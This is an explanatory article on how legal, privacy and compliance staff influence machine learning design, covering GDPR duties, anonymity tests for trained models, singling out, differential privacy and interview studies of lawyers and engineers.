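# How legal and compliance teams shape machine learning development inside companies

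## What do legal and compliance teams do in a company that builds machine learning?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which the program, or "model", learns its behaviour from patterns in data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Companies that build models must obey laws on personal data, discrimination, copyright and exports, and since 2025 the largest developers have also had safety duties. Many of these laws use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which are too vague for engineers to implement directly. A large part of the work of legal and compliance staff is deciding what those words mean for a particular dataset or release.

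*Industry Unbound*, Waldman's study of how technology companies handle privacy law, reports that the industry has hired thousands of privacy professionals, privacy lawyers and data protection officers. Waldman concludes that their work "rarely has more than marginal effect on technology design". If he is right, much of modern regulation has a weak foundation, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rely on a company's own staff to interpret them and monitor compliance. His conclusion concerns privacy, though, and lawyers and engineers also work together on fairness auditing and export control, under different arrangements.

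### Who they are and what they can decide

Product counsel are lawyers who work with a product team across many fields of law. *Product Counsel*, a short account of the job by the law firm Fenwick, describes a lawyer who joins the team early, spots legal problems of every sort, hands the hard ones to specialists and helps find a less risky way to meet the same need. This last task probably has the most effect on what engineers build, since it leads to a different design and not just a warning.

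The privacy office oversees how the company handles personal data. By Waldman's account, privacy staff write policies, turn legal requirements into technical specifications, carry out internal assessments and manage audits. The GDPR also requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer, for example if they monitor people regularly, systematically and on a large scale. WP29, the group through which EU privacy regulators coordinated until 2018, counted credit scoring, fraud detection, location tracking and behavioural advertising as monitoring, so the requirement covers many companies that build machine learning.

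The data protection officer is well protected but has little power. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, *Position of the data protection officer*, the company may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. But Article 39 only requires the officer to inform, advise, monitor and deal with the regulator. It does not give the officer the task of approving systems. According to WP29, the company makes the decision and remains responsible. If the company rejects the officer's advice, WP29 recommends that it record its reasons and let the officer present a dissent to top management, but management does not have to change its mind. A company could add approval to the officer's duties, but the GDPR bars extra tasks that create a conflict of interests, and an officer who approved a system and later monitored it would arguably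 be checking their own decision.

Trade compliance staff handle export controls and sanctions. They work out whether a chip, program or technical document needs a government licence before it goes to a given country or person, and they screen customers. Their refusals tend to carry more weight than a privacy officer's, because once they establish that an export needs a licence, exporting without one is an offence.

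The compliance team works to keep the company within the law in general. It writes codes of conduct, trains staff and investigates breaches. American companies build these departments partly with prosecutors in mind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, has the resources and authority to function, and works in practice. The 2024 revision added AI risks to what prosecutors consider, according to the speech in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. Internal audit checks whether other teams' controls exist and work, and reports to the board.

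Auditors have a standard scheme for sorting these jobs, the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (The IIA). The first line is managers and the teams that build and sell products, who own the risk. The second line is compliance and other risk specialists, who support, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit, the third line, makes no management decisions and does not vouch for work it recently ran itself. The IIA replaced its paper on the model in July 2026 but kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

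The second line is the weak spot in this scheme. Its members have to challenge managers, yet according to the earlier IIA paper, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. They can advise before a decision and check afterwards, but they mostly lack the power to block work by withholding approval. Outside export control, that power usually exists only because the company has made a rule granting it, and the executives who made the rule can waive it.

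### One model's path through the company

Suppose a company wants to train a language model on its customers' support conversations and sell it as an automated assistant. Legal and compliance teams would get involved at roughly the following points, though practice differs between companies.

| Stage | What engineers decide | Who can change the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Which conversations to copy, which fields to keep, for how long | Privacy staff, by cutting fields or storage time; product counsel, by checking contracts and licences | The executive in charge, on their advice; privacy staff themselves if the company requires their signature |
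| Training | Which machines to use, in which country, and who may handle the model | Trade compliance, by limiting places and people; privacy staff, by limiting access to raw data | Trade compliance, where the company lacks a licence it needs |
| Evaluation | Which tests to run and what score is good enough | Product counsel and compliance staff, by adding tests or proposing a pass mark | Whoever holds the pass mark, if the company has made it binding |
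| Release | Which customers, which countries, which default settings | Product counsel and privacy staff, through defaults, notices and contract terms | Trade compliance, for barred customers; any group whose signature the company requires |
| Monitoring | Which logs to keep, when to retrain or withdraw the model | The data protection officer, by reporting problems upward; internal audit, through its findings | Executives; from outside, a regulator or a court |

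Changes get harder to make from the top of the table to the bottom. Before training, a company can remove customers' home addresses by deleting a column. After training, traces of those addresses may remain in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the reliable way to remove them is to train again. The GDPR seems to have been written with something like this in mind. The duty in Article 25 begins when a company chooses how it will process data and continues while it does so, and Article 35 requires a company to assess the impact of high-risk processing before that processing starts.

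Legal staff can only contribute to the early stages of a project if somebody tells them about it. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 people in 28 organisations about where data scientists and software engineers have trouble working together. They had most trouble working out requirements, negotiating over the quality and quantity of training data, and joining the model to the rest of the software. The study was not about lawyers, but a legal limit on data has to be raised during the first two of these activities or it comes too late. Teams don't always start from requirements, though. One eight-person team in the study, which was making a health product for a government client, trained its model first and then built the product around it. A lawyer who first saw that project at release would have found the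 data decisions already made.

### Rules, standards and process duties

How much a lawyer can usefully tell the team at the data stage depends on the kind of duty. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher Hart (1958) gave the classic example of a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Logic cannot decide those cases, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". He later called this feature of law its "open texture", and an open-textured duty is one whose wording does not settle how it applies to the case in hand.

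The American legal theorist Lon Fuller disputed that even the core is solid. As *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts, he replied that the language of a rule could never determine any outcome by itself. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule keeps it out. For a company's lawyers, this dispute matters less than the fact that somebody has to decide how a rule applies. Hart was thinking of judges, but inside a company a product lawyer or a privacy engineer decides years before any judge looks at the matter, if a judge ever does.

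Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule, such as "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour", fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves it to be decided later. Rules also have borderline cases, as the park example shows, but fewer than standards do. Engineers can build to a rule quite directly, but a rule written for one technology may fit the next one badly. A standard adapts to new technology but gives engineers no number to aim at.

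Article 25 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), contains some of each. It requires companies to build data protection into a system from the start, a duty known as privacy by design. Under its first paragraph, companies must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", but they may weigh "the state of the art, the cost of implementation" and the risks to people when choosing them. This is a heavily qualified standard. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave warned before the GDPR took effect that flaws in the article would probably weaken its influence on how engineers develop systems. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded WP29, tried to strengthen the duty in guidelines finalized in 2020, which identified the core obligation as the effective implementation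 of data protection principles.

The second paragraph of Article 25 comes closer to a rule. By default, a company may process only the data it needs for each purpose and may not make a person's data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person takes some step. An engineer can implement the second requirement almost as written, for example by making new profiles private. What a company "needs" for a purpose remains open to argument. The text may also change. EU member states agreed in October 2026 on the revisions they want to the bloc's data rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

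Process duties, by contrast, require a company to follow a procedure but leave the result largely to the company. The standard example is the impact assessment in Article 35. Such duties are comparatively easy to fulfil and to prove, and a team can do a careful assessment and then build exactly the system it had planned. But the assessment may be the only time a privacy lawyer sees the design while the engineers can still change it.

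### Five kinds of interface

Whatever the duty, lawyers and engineers need some regular point at which they pass decisions to each other. Software engineers call the boundary between two components an interface, and Nahar and colleagues describe it as the place where teams negotiate who does what. The word suits legal work just as well. Five kinds of interface recur in companies, and the support assistant can illustrate them all:

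- A review gate is an approval that a product, dataset or model must obtain before work continues or a release goes out. The team cannot copy any conversations until a privacy lawyer has signed the impact assessment.
- An embedded specialist is a person with legal, privacy or safety expertise who works inside an engineering team. A privacy engineer on the team writes the code that strips names out of the conversations.
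- A built-in control is a legal limit that the software itself enforces. The database refuses to hand a training job any conversation from a customer who opted out.
- A numerical threshold is a measurable limit, set by a regulator or a company, that decides whether a rule applies or whether the company has met it. The assistant stays unreleased if it misunderstands non-native speakers more than 1.2 times as often as native ones.
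- An outside verifier is a person or firm, independent of the developer, that checks whether the developer has met a duty. An auditor tests whether conversations that customers deleted are really gone.

Companies combine these. For example, the threshold for non-native speakers is enforced only if somebody measures the error rates and a review gate or software holds back a model that fails.

### Telling whether an interface worked

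This section judges each legal or compliance activity by whether it led engineers to build a different system. Dropping a field from the dataset, switching a default from public to private, and delaying a release for a fix all count. A signed form, a training course or a new committee counts only if it led to such a change. The test is strict because companies can adopt the outward signs of obedience without changing their conduct (symbolic compliance, or "box-ticking"), and those signs can come to define what the law requires, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman named legal endogeneity. The Justice Department similarly asks whether a compliance programme works in practice, although its concern is misconduct, not design.

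The test somewhat underrates interfaces that work by deterrence. If engineers know that the privacy lawyer will refuse a face-recognition feature, they may never propose it, so there is no refusal to find. In such cases, the best evidence comes from comparing one company before and after a change, or similar companies with and without it.

Comparisons like that are rare, mostly because outsiders can't see the work. Legal privilege protects confidential advice between lawyers and clients, so the most direct record of what a lawyer told an engineering team normally stays confidential even in a lawsuit. Article 38 of the GDPR also binds data protection officers to secrecy or confidentiality. Waldman found that some companies insisted on approving academic research before publication, and some threatened to cut off researchers' access to data. He spent nearly four years on fieldwork, using interviews,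 surveys, internal protocols and observation of design meetings, and had about as much access as an outsider gets.

Interviews are the most common substitute, but they have known faults. Nahar and colleagues could speak to only one person in several of the organisations they studied, and developers on government-related projects turned them down more often than others did. Researchers have also paid little attention to lawyers. Mansi and Riedl (2024) argue in *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* that the design of AI systems has largely overlooked lawyers' influence, but the lawyers they have in mind write regulations or handle disputes after harm has occurred. In-house lawyers who sit with a team while it chooses its data barely appear. Court records and regulators' decisions fill some of the gap, because an investigation can make internal emails and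 policies public. But these records come from companies that were sued or investigated, so they over-represent failures.

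## How does a vague legal duty become an engineering requirement, and where does the translation fail?

A legal duty usually reaches engineers in six steps: the legal text, an interpretation of it, a company policy, a technical requirement, a test, and stored evidence of the result. For example, the GDPR lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. Suppose a company wants to train an assistant on its customers' support conversations. Its privacy lawyer might decide that the need ends a year after a complaint closes, because customers rarely reopen one later. The company adopts twelve months as its policy. Engineers write a program that deletes conversations past the limit every night, a test checks for any that remain, and the system saves the result in case a regulator asks for it.

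The second step replaces the vague part of the duty with a fixed period of twelve months, and everyone works to that figure from then on. The test can confirm that the program deletes conversations on time, but not that twelve months was the right period. If the lawyer chose wrongly, every later step repeats the mistake.

Machine learning makes the chain harder to follow from the fourth step on. In ordinary software, engineers can write a legal limit into the code and a reviewer can read it there. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025) point out in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* that engineers can only steer a model's behaviour indirectly and then measure the result. Several measurements can plausibly represent the same duty, and nobody knows for certain which one an authority would accept until it rules. Improving one measurement can also worsen another in ways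 nobody can predict before training.

In the storage example, deleting a conversation after twelve months does not remove what the model has already learned from it. Whether that matters legally depends on whether the model itself counts as personal data.

### Is a trained model anonymous?

The GDPR covers only personal data, which Article 4 defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. According to Hanson and colleagues, if the support model contains personal data, the company must be able to remove a person's data from the model on request, must remove data it no longer needs, and must protect the model against attacks that recover training data. Removal is the expensive part because it may require retraining.

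Companies have another reason to want a model classed as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers a company that trains a model unlawfully and then anonymizes it. If the company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. If personal data remain in the model, regulators decide case by case how far the breach affects its later use.

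The opinion answers questions from the Irish data protection regulator. The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone extracts training data about individuals directly from it is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. In webinar slides, the EDPB (2025) used "very unlikely" instead of "insignificant".

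Neither phrase contains a number. In American hiring law, engineers can at least start from the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates against an 80% threshold, but the EDPB has set no such threshold for models. Someone at the company has to choose one, and for the support assistant the process might go like this.

The lawyers first decide which attackers to consider. They include customers, who can type anything into the assistant. A thief or disloyal employee with a copy of the weights could do much more, and the lawyers would struggle to exclude them because the EDPB's test includes direct extraction from the model. Next they decide what counts as a leak. A model that recites a customer's phone number obviously leaks. A membership inference attack reveals only whether a given person's data was in the training set. That reveals far more about an addiction clinic's patients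 than about a shoe shop's customers. Suppose the lawyers decide that a leak means revealing contact details or order histories.

Engineers then test the model on 10,000 customers picked at random from the 500,000 in the training data. For each one, they give the model the customer's name and the opening line of a real conversation, let it continue 100 times, and search the output for that customer's address, phone number and orders. They repeat this on a second model trained without those customers' data, because a model can guess some details, such as a city from a dialling code. The first model fails if it produces any customer's details that the second does not.

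If the model passes with zero hits in *n* random trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb in statistics. Here that is 3 in 10,000, or up to 150 of the 500,000 customers. Engineers can calculate that limit, but whether 150 exposed people are "insignificant" is a legal judgment. If no lawyer takes part, the engineers make that judgment when they choose the sample size.

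| Step | What the company settles for the support assistant | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | The GDPR covers information about identifiable people | Made by legislators |
| Interpretation | Extraction must be an insignificant risk, by any means reasonably likely to be used | Legal |
| Company policy | Which attackers count, what counts as a leak, how many exposed people are too many | Legal, with engineers explaining what attackers can do |
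| Technical requirement | Strip out names and numbers, remove duplicate conversations, limit how much the model can memorise | Technical |
| Test | 10,000 customers, 100 attempts each, a second model for comparison | Technical, apart from the pass mark |
| Stored evidence | Attack code, model version, results, and the lawyers' reasons | Technical to collect, legal to judge |

The result also holds only for this attack, and somebody may invent a better one next year, so the stored evidence needs the lawyers' reasons as well as the score. The EDPB expects regulators to review the company's documentation, and a regulator who thinks the company ignored the most dangerous attackers will give little weight to zero scores for the others. According to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a company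 must show with evidence that training data cannot be extracted, for example through model inversion, an attack that works backwards from a model's outputs to the data behind them. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* recommends a standing procedure for assessing anonymity and recording the risk of extraction.

### Turning "singling out" into mathematics

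The pass mark in this example is fairly arbitrary, but at least one of the vague terms behind it can be defined mathematically. Under WP29's older approach to anonymity, mentioned in the EDPB's slides, a company can either analyse the whole risk of identification or check whether anyone could single out a person, link records about them, or infer facts about them. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020), by the computer scientists Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, gives a formal definition of singling out.

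A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a record, such as "was this person born on 12 March?" Its weight is the chance that the answer is yes for a random member of the population. A predicate isolates a person if exactly one record in the dataset matches it.

Isolation can't be the harm by itself, because it often happens by luck. If each of *n* people fits a predicate with probability *w*, the chance that exactly one of them does is

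*n* · *w* · (1 − *w*)^(*n* − 1).

When *w* is 1/*n*, this becomes (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), which approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *n* grows. So someone who has never seen a dataset of 365 people can say "born on 12 March" and isolate exactly one person more than a third of the time.

An attacker is unlikely to succeed by luck when the predicate is much rarer. In a dataset of a million people, a predicate that fits one person in a trillion will isolate somebody about once in a million tries. If an attacker who has studied a published table or model can regularly produce predicates that rare, each fitting exactly one record, the publication must have revealed something about the data. Cohen and Nissim therefore count a release as secure against singling out if it doesn't let an attacker do appreciably better than chance with very rare predicates.

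This is a problem for k-anonymity, a popular technique that coarsens a table until each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Ages become decades, for example, and postcodes become districts. If a table with *k* = 7 has many columns, the description of a group of seven people may be so detailed that hardly anyone else in the population fits it. An attacker can then add a condition that one person in seven meets, such as "born on a Tuesday". By the formula above, with seven people and a weight of 1/7, the longer description has a 40% chance of fitting exactly one of them. If it does, the attacker has isolated a person with a predicate of tiny weight. Cohen and Nissim concluded that k-anonymity does not prevent singling out, although WP29 had said in its 2014 opinion on anonymisation that it did.

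The GDPR's recitals mention singling out as a way of identifying someone. A lawyer could still object that this attacker doesn't know anybody's name and has learned nothing useful. I think that objection has some force as common sense, but it is weaker as a reading of the GDPR.

Differential privacy does better. It adds random noise to a computation, such as training a model, so that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the engineers choose. Suppose the attacker produces a predicate of weight *w*. If the data had held a stranger's record in place of Anna's, the predicate would fit Anna only by chance, with probability *w*. With her record in the data, that probability is at most *e*^ε · *w*. The chance of isolating any of *n* people is therefore at most *n* · *e*^ε · *w*. For a million people, a one-in-a-trillion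 predicate and ε = 1, that is less than three in a million.

For the support assistant, this guarantee would cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, unlike the extraction test. But the noise usually makes the model less accurate, and the engineers have to apply the limit per customer, not per conversation, since one customer may have written fifty times. Somebody also has to choose ε. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8, so a lawyer who hears only that the team "used differential privacy" learns very little about the protection. A model that prevents singling out may still let someone link records or infer facts about people.

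### Has the EU changed the definition of personal data?

The GDPR's definition of personal data in Article 4 has not changed, although the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to it in November 2025. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission wanted to take account of a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice affirmed that pseudonymised data can be personal data in certain circumstances. Pseudonymised data is data in which, for example, a code replaces a person's name.

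The proposal would have helped with the pass mark. Its explanatory text appears in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working document for the member states. Citing the court, it treats the risk of identification as insignificant where the law prohibits identification or it is impossible in practice, for example because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. It also calls on the Commission and the EDPB to set technical criteria, which could have moved part of the decision about the 150 customers from the company to regulators.

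The member states' draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the Commission's new paragraph. Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, reported that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposed it. White reports that the member states' October position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The Commission's paragraph therefore looks unlikely to return.

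### Choosing between several translations

Anonymity is only one duty, and a real model has to meet several at once. Hanson and colleagues propose a five-stage method for this:

1. Lawyers list the duties that apply, commit to the reading of each that they think an authority would find correct, and turn these readings into requirements with the help of engineers.
2. Lawyers and data scientists together list technical ways to meet each requirement and choose a measure for it.
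3. Data scientists combine the options and train a model for each workable combination.
4. They score every model on every measure, so that the team can see what it gives up by choosing one over another.
5. The team picks a model and writes down the legal case for it.

The lawyers have to commit to a reading of the law in stage one. If they already knew which model performed best, they would have an incentive to find a reading that allowed it, and they probably could.

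Hanson and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary bank that wants a model to flag transactions for possible money laundering. The bank's lawyers arrive at five requirements: the model must use no more personal data than necessary, not discriminate by gender, not count as personal data itself, be explainable to supervisors, and catch enough laundering. They handle a sixth issue, the right to contest automated decisions, outside the model by having people decide whether to freeze an account.

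The team then writes one or two technical versions of each requirement. For gender, it deletes the column and may also adjust borderline decisions to even out results between men and women. To limit data, it stops adding records once more would barely improve the model, and it may also apply k-anonymity with *k* = 7. K-anonymity can also serve the personal data requirement, which reduces the options to eight combinations. Three of them show the main conflict. Recall is the share of laundering cases that the model catches, and disparity measures how unevenly it flags men and women with similar wealth and sources of income.

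| Combination | Recall | Gender disparity | Share of data used | k-anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 84% | No |
| Set 3 (chosen) | 0.93 | 0.11 | 70% | Yes |
| Set 7 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 72% | Yes |

Hanson and colleagues drew up these plausible values from earlier research rather than measuring them, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence that it works. The team chooses Set 3, mostly because it gains k-anonymity while losing one point of recall. It accepts the gender disparity because it considers some disparity normal and thinks circumstances missing from the data probably explain part of it. Another team could defend Set 7, which would miss 40 more cases in every 1,000 but nearly remove the disparity. The method doesn't determine which choice is right, but it shows the lawyers the tradeoffs of each option before they choose, which rarely happens when engineers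 train one model and send it for approval.

The case has two weak spots. First, the team rates the risk of re-identification in words, from "very low" to "very high", and never tests it by attacking the model. Hanson and colleagues concede that attack tests would be more rigorous but consider the ratings acceptable because the bank will not share the model. Cohen and Nissim's result suggests that *k* = 7 is poor support for a rating of "very low", although their attack works on a published table and the bank publishes none. Second, the written justification calls the chosen model a random forest, while the paper's tables show a logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. This hardly matters in an illustration, but a real bank would be storing evidence for a model it was not running.

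Software can do some of the translation. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, had a language model convert passages from 13 American state laws on data breaches into Python code that records who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. The code passed 89.4% of their tests. In their worked example, from Maryland, a company must notify people "as soon as reasonably practicable" after the police lift their objection. The code marks this as an obligation and ties it to the right condition, but stores the phrase only as plain text. Better language models will presumably make fewer structural errors, but someone will still have to decide how many days are reasonable.

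### Where lawyers and engineers misunderstand each other

Interviews suggest that many lawyers and data scientists neither meet nor understand each other, although Hanson and colleagues assume they do both. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models, and four in legal and compliance roles at audit firms.

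Lawyers and engineers attach different meanings to the same words. To a lawyer, accurate data means that each person's record is correct, while engineers check whether a processed dataset preserves statistical patterns. If 200 of the support assistant's 500,000 customer records contain the wrong address, the engineers' checks will probably pass because so few errors barely change any pattern, but the company has still failed 200 people who have a right to correct data. Engineers may also add noise to records to protect privacy, which deliberately makes individual records wrong. The contrast between the two meanings is Wang and Groth's own summary. They did not measure it, but it fits what their interviewees said about their work.

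It was just as unclear who was responsible. One data analyst had expected the legal team to review certain procedures, while "Legal thought we were controlling it". Both sides wanted the lawyers involved earlier. A compliance specialist described teams that treated approval of the first design as permission to do whatever they liked until the next major review, even though adding one data source to a model can create new legal duties.

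Storing evidence, the last step of the chain, also caused trouble. A data scientist at a bank joked about having to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to reconstruct a dataset's history. The same person spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language. Engineers who received a deletion request could remove the record from the main table but not from the features and older training sets that other teams had derived from it. These accounts come from a small sample that the researchers recruited through their own contacts and at industry events, and nobody checked them against the companies' systems.

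A larger companion survey, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), collected complete responses from 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries, starting in November 2024. Those who worked with legal teams were familiar with 3.81 aspects of data protection on average, compared with 1.94 for the rest, and felt responsible for 2.40 aspects, compared with 1.26. The difference may be a benefit of collaboration, as Wang and colleagues interpret it, but it could also reflect the sector. People in healthcare and the public sector scored far higher than people in retail or technology, and heavily regulated employers are likely to have both more lawyers and better-informed engineers. The survey also measured what people said they knew, which can differ from what they built. Half of the respondents who handled personal data knew about privacy-enhancing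 technologies, but only 41% of those who knew felt responsible for putting them in place.

A laboratory experiment in *Sorry for bugging you so much* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing what people build. The paper follows up *"Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that"* (2024), an earlier study by three of the same researchers. Developers in that study reported too little support with privacy requirements and often felt that the requirements restricted how they could build software. Even in larger companies with legal experts on staff, communication between the experts and the developers was often limited. The experiment tried to remedy this by putting an expert within developers' reach.

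Thirty professional developers in Germany spent an average of more than three hours extending a health app. Three of their tasks each contained a hidden privacy problem. Deleting a user's account required deleting the user from the backups too. A search tool for doctors had to keep them from seeing other doctors' patients. A function that emailed advertisements needed the users' consent. Ten developers got the tasks with no mention of privacy, ten were told to comply with privacy law, and ten were told the same and could chat with a certified data protection officer.

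| Group | Working solutions | Fully compliant solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 28 of 40 | 1 of 30 |
| Instruction to comply | 28 of 38 | 3 of 29 |
| Instruction and expert chat | 30 of 40 | 7 of 30 |

Including partial attempts, the totals were 3, 6 and 8. The expert group did best, but more than three-quarters of its solutions still fell short, and only four of its ten members contacted the expert. Three of those four produced five of the group's seven compliant solutions. The advice may have worked, or the more careful developers may have been more likely to ask. The experiment had only ten people in each group, so it can't separate the two explanations. One developer who didn't ask was afraid of asking too much. The one who used the chat most apologised for it, and the paper takes its title from that apology.

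Ignorance explains only part of the result. In interviews afterwards, 28 of the 30 developers said that doctors should not have free access to every patient's data, but only six had fully built that restriction into the search tool. Twenty-two named consent as the key to the advertising task, but only two had built in a check for it. Some may have seen the problem only when an interviewer raised it. Others said they had noticed it and carried on because they wanted a working feature first, the flaw was already in the app, or they thought privacy was somebody else's job.

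A company could let a reviewer reject the code and have its expert look at the work instead of waiting for questions, but the experiment did neither. The results may also not carry over to developers who rely on AI assistants, since only one participant asked a chatbot about privacy.

The search task produced more compliant solutions than the other two tasks combined, probably because the app already had a system through which patients gave doctors permission to see their records. Five of the six developers who fully solved the task connected the search to that system, so advice probably had little to do with their success. The backup and advertisement tasks required developers to build the protection themselves, and hardly anyone did. Six solutions are weak evidence, but they suggest that legal staff may achieve more by getting engineers to build one good permission system than by answering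 questions about each new feature.

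## Do privacy officers and privacy reviews change what gets built?

Privacy officers and privacy reviews sometimes change what gets built, mostly in companies where a regulator or the top executives have given privacy staff some power. The evidence is thin, because nearly all of it comes from interviews, and the two main research projects interviewed people in different jobs. The privacy officers interviewed for one project described companies working hard to deserve their customers' trust, while few of the engineers interviewed for the other could remember discussing a design with a privacy officer.

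### What privacy officers reported

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed almost a hundred privacy officers, regulators and other professionals in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They wanted to explain why American companies had begun to spend heavily on chief privacy officers, training and certification even though American privacy statutes were a weak patchwork and had barely changed.

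Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy in Europe* (2013), attribute a change in how American officers approached privacy to pressures outside the statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, had become an active privacy enforcer. State laws forced companies to disclose data breaches, which brought bad press, and privacy managers had formed a profession that shared its methods. Officers came to treat privacy as a matter of managing risk and keeping customers' trust, whereas the older approach had centred on notifying people and asking for their consent.

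Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest privacy practices in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. An officer who must predict what a regulator will call "unfair" has to follow new cases and complaints and has a reason to ask to join product meetings, whereas an officer with a precise list of duties can stop once the list is complete. In both countries, the leading companies combined a powerful privacy officer, who had access to top executives, with trained staff across the business units. French and Spanish companies leaned towards compliance processes. Spanish officers tended to be rule-bound and isolated, although some Spanish high-tech companies had begun to spread privacy work more widely.

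The European comparison is useful because Germany, France and Spain were all applying the same EU directive, which the GDPR later replaced. But the countries also differed in their regulators, business cultures and public concern about privacy, so ambiguity may be only part of the explanation. Bamberger and Mulligan called the lessons of their 2013 article tentative.

### What engineers reported

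In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) examined whether privacy officers' ideas had reached the people who write the software. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers in the United States, and 14 lawyers at law firms.

Most of the engineers and lawyers understood privacy much more narrowly than the privacy officers did. Some engineers thought it meant telling users what happens to their data. Nine equated it with encryption, and others spoke of it as security. Almost all the lawyers thought of it as notice and choice, and one said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because nobody else read them.

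Few engineers recalled a one-to-one meeting with a lawyer or privacy professional about their work. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case through a five-minute video. Several in-house lawyers said they waited for design teams to come to them. That arrangement fails when engineers don't recognise a privacy problem. The German experiment, which offered a data protection officer on chat, suggests that many won't ask for help even when it is easy to get.

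Some companies required privacy reviews. Former Google employees told Waldman that the privacy team had to approve products at the end of the design process. They said the reviewers mostly wanted to know whether anyone could hack the product, and one manager announced that privacy had "checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Google's privacy staff were also supposed to work inside design teams, so a company can formally have both required reviews and embedded specialists and still get little from either.

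### How a company's procedures can replace the law

Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, which she developed from American employment law, offers an explanation for reviews of this kind. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes the theory in six stages, then applies it to privacy.

The process begins with a vague law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but does not define discrimination. In the second stage, personnel managers and lawyers tell employers what the law requires. They tend to present it as a risk of being sued, because that is what their employers worry about.

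In the third stage these professionals build visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices, and copy them from one another. Edelman's early study, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, found that complaint procedures for non-union workers grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983. She also cites a separate survey of 64 organisations, in which about a third of companies with at least 100 employees had such a procedure in 1984, up from 10–15% five years earlier.

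Companies then start to apply the law inside these structures, a process Edelman calls managerialization. A woman who believes her employer passed her over because of her sex takes the matter to a diversity officer, and that officer's colleagues, who work for the company she is accusing, decide whether she has a case. In the fifth stage, she tries to enforce her rights anyway. The company's lawyers point to the procedure, some employees give up, and those who sue may end up arguing about whether the procedure was adequate.

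In the last stage, judges defer to the structures. They first mention that the company has a complaint procedure, later treat it as relevant evidence, and finally accept it as enough. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that merely having a procedure did not protect an employer from a harassment claim, but suggested that a better one might have helped. By 1998 it had turned that suggestion into a formal defence for certain cases, so procedures that companies had invented to show compliance became part of the law. An employer could escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the means it provided.

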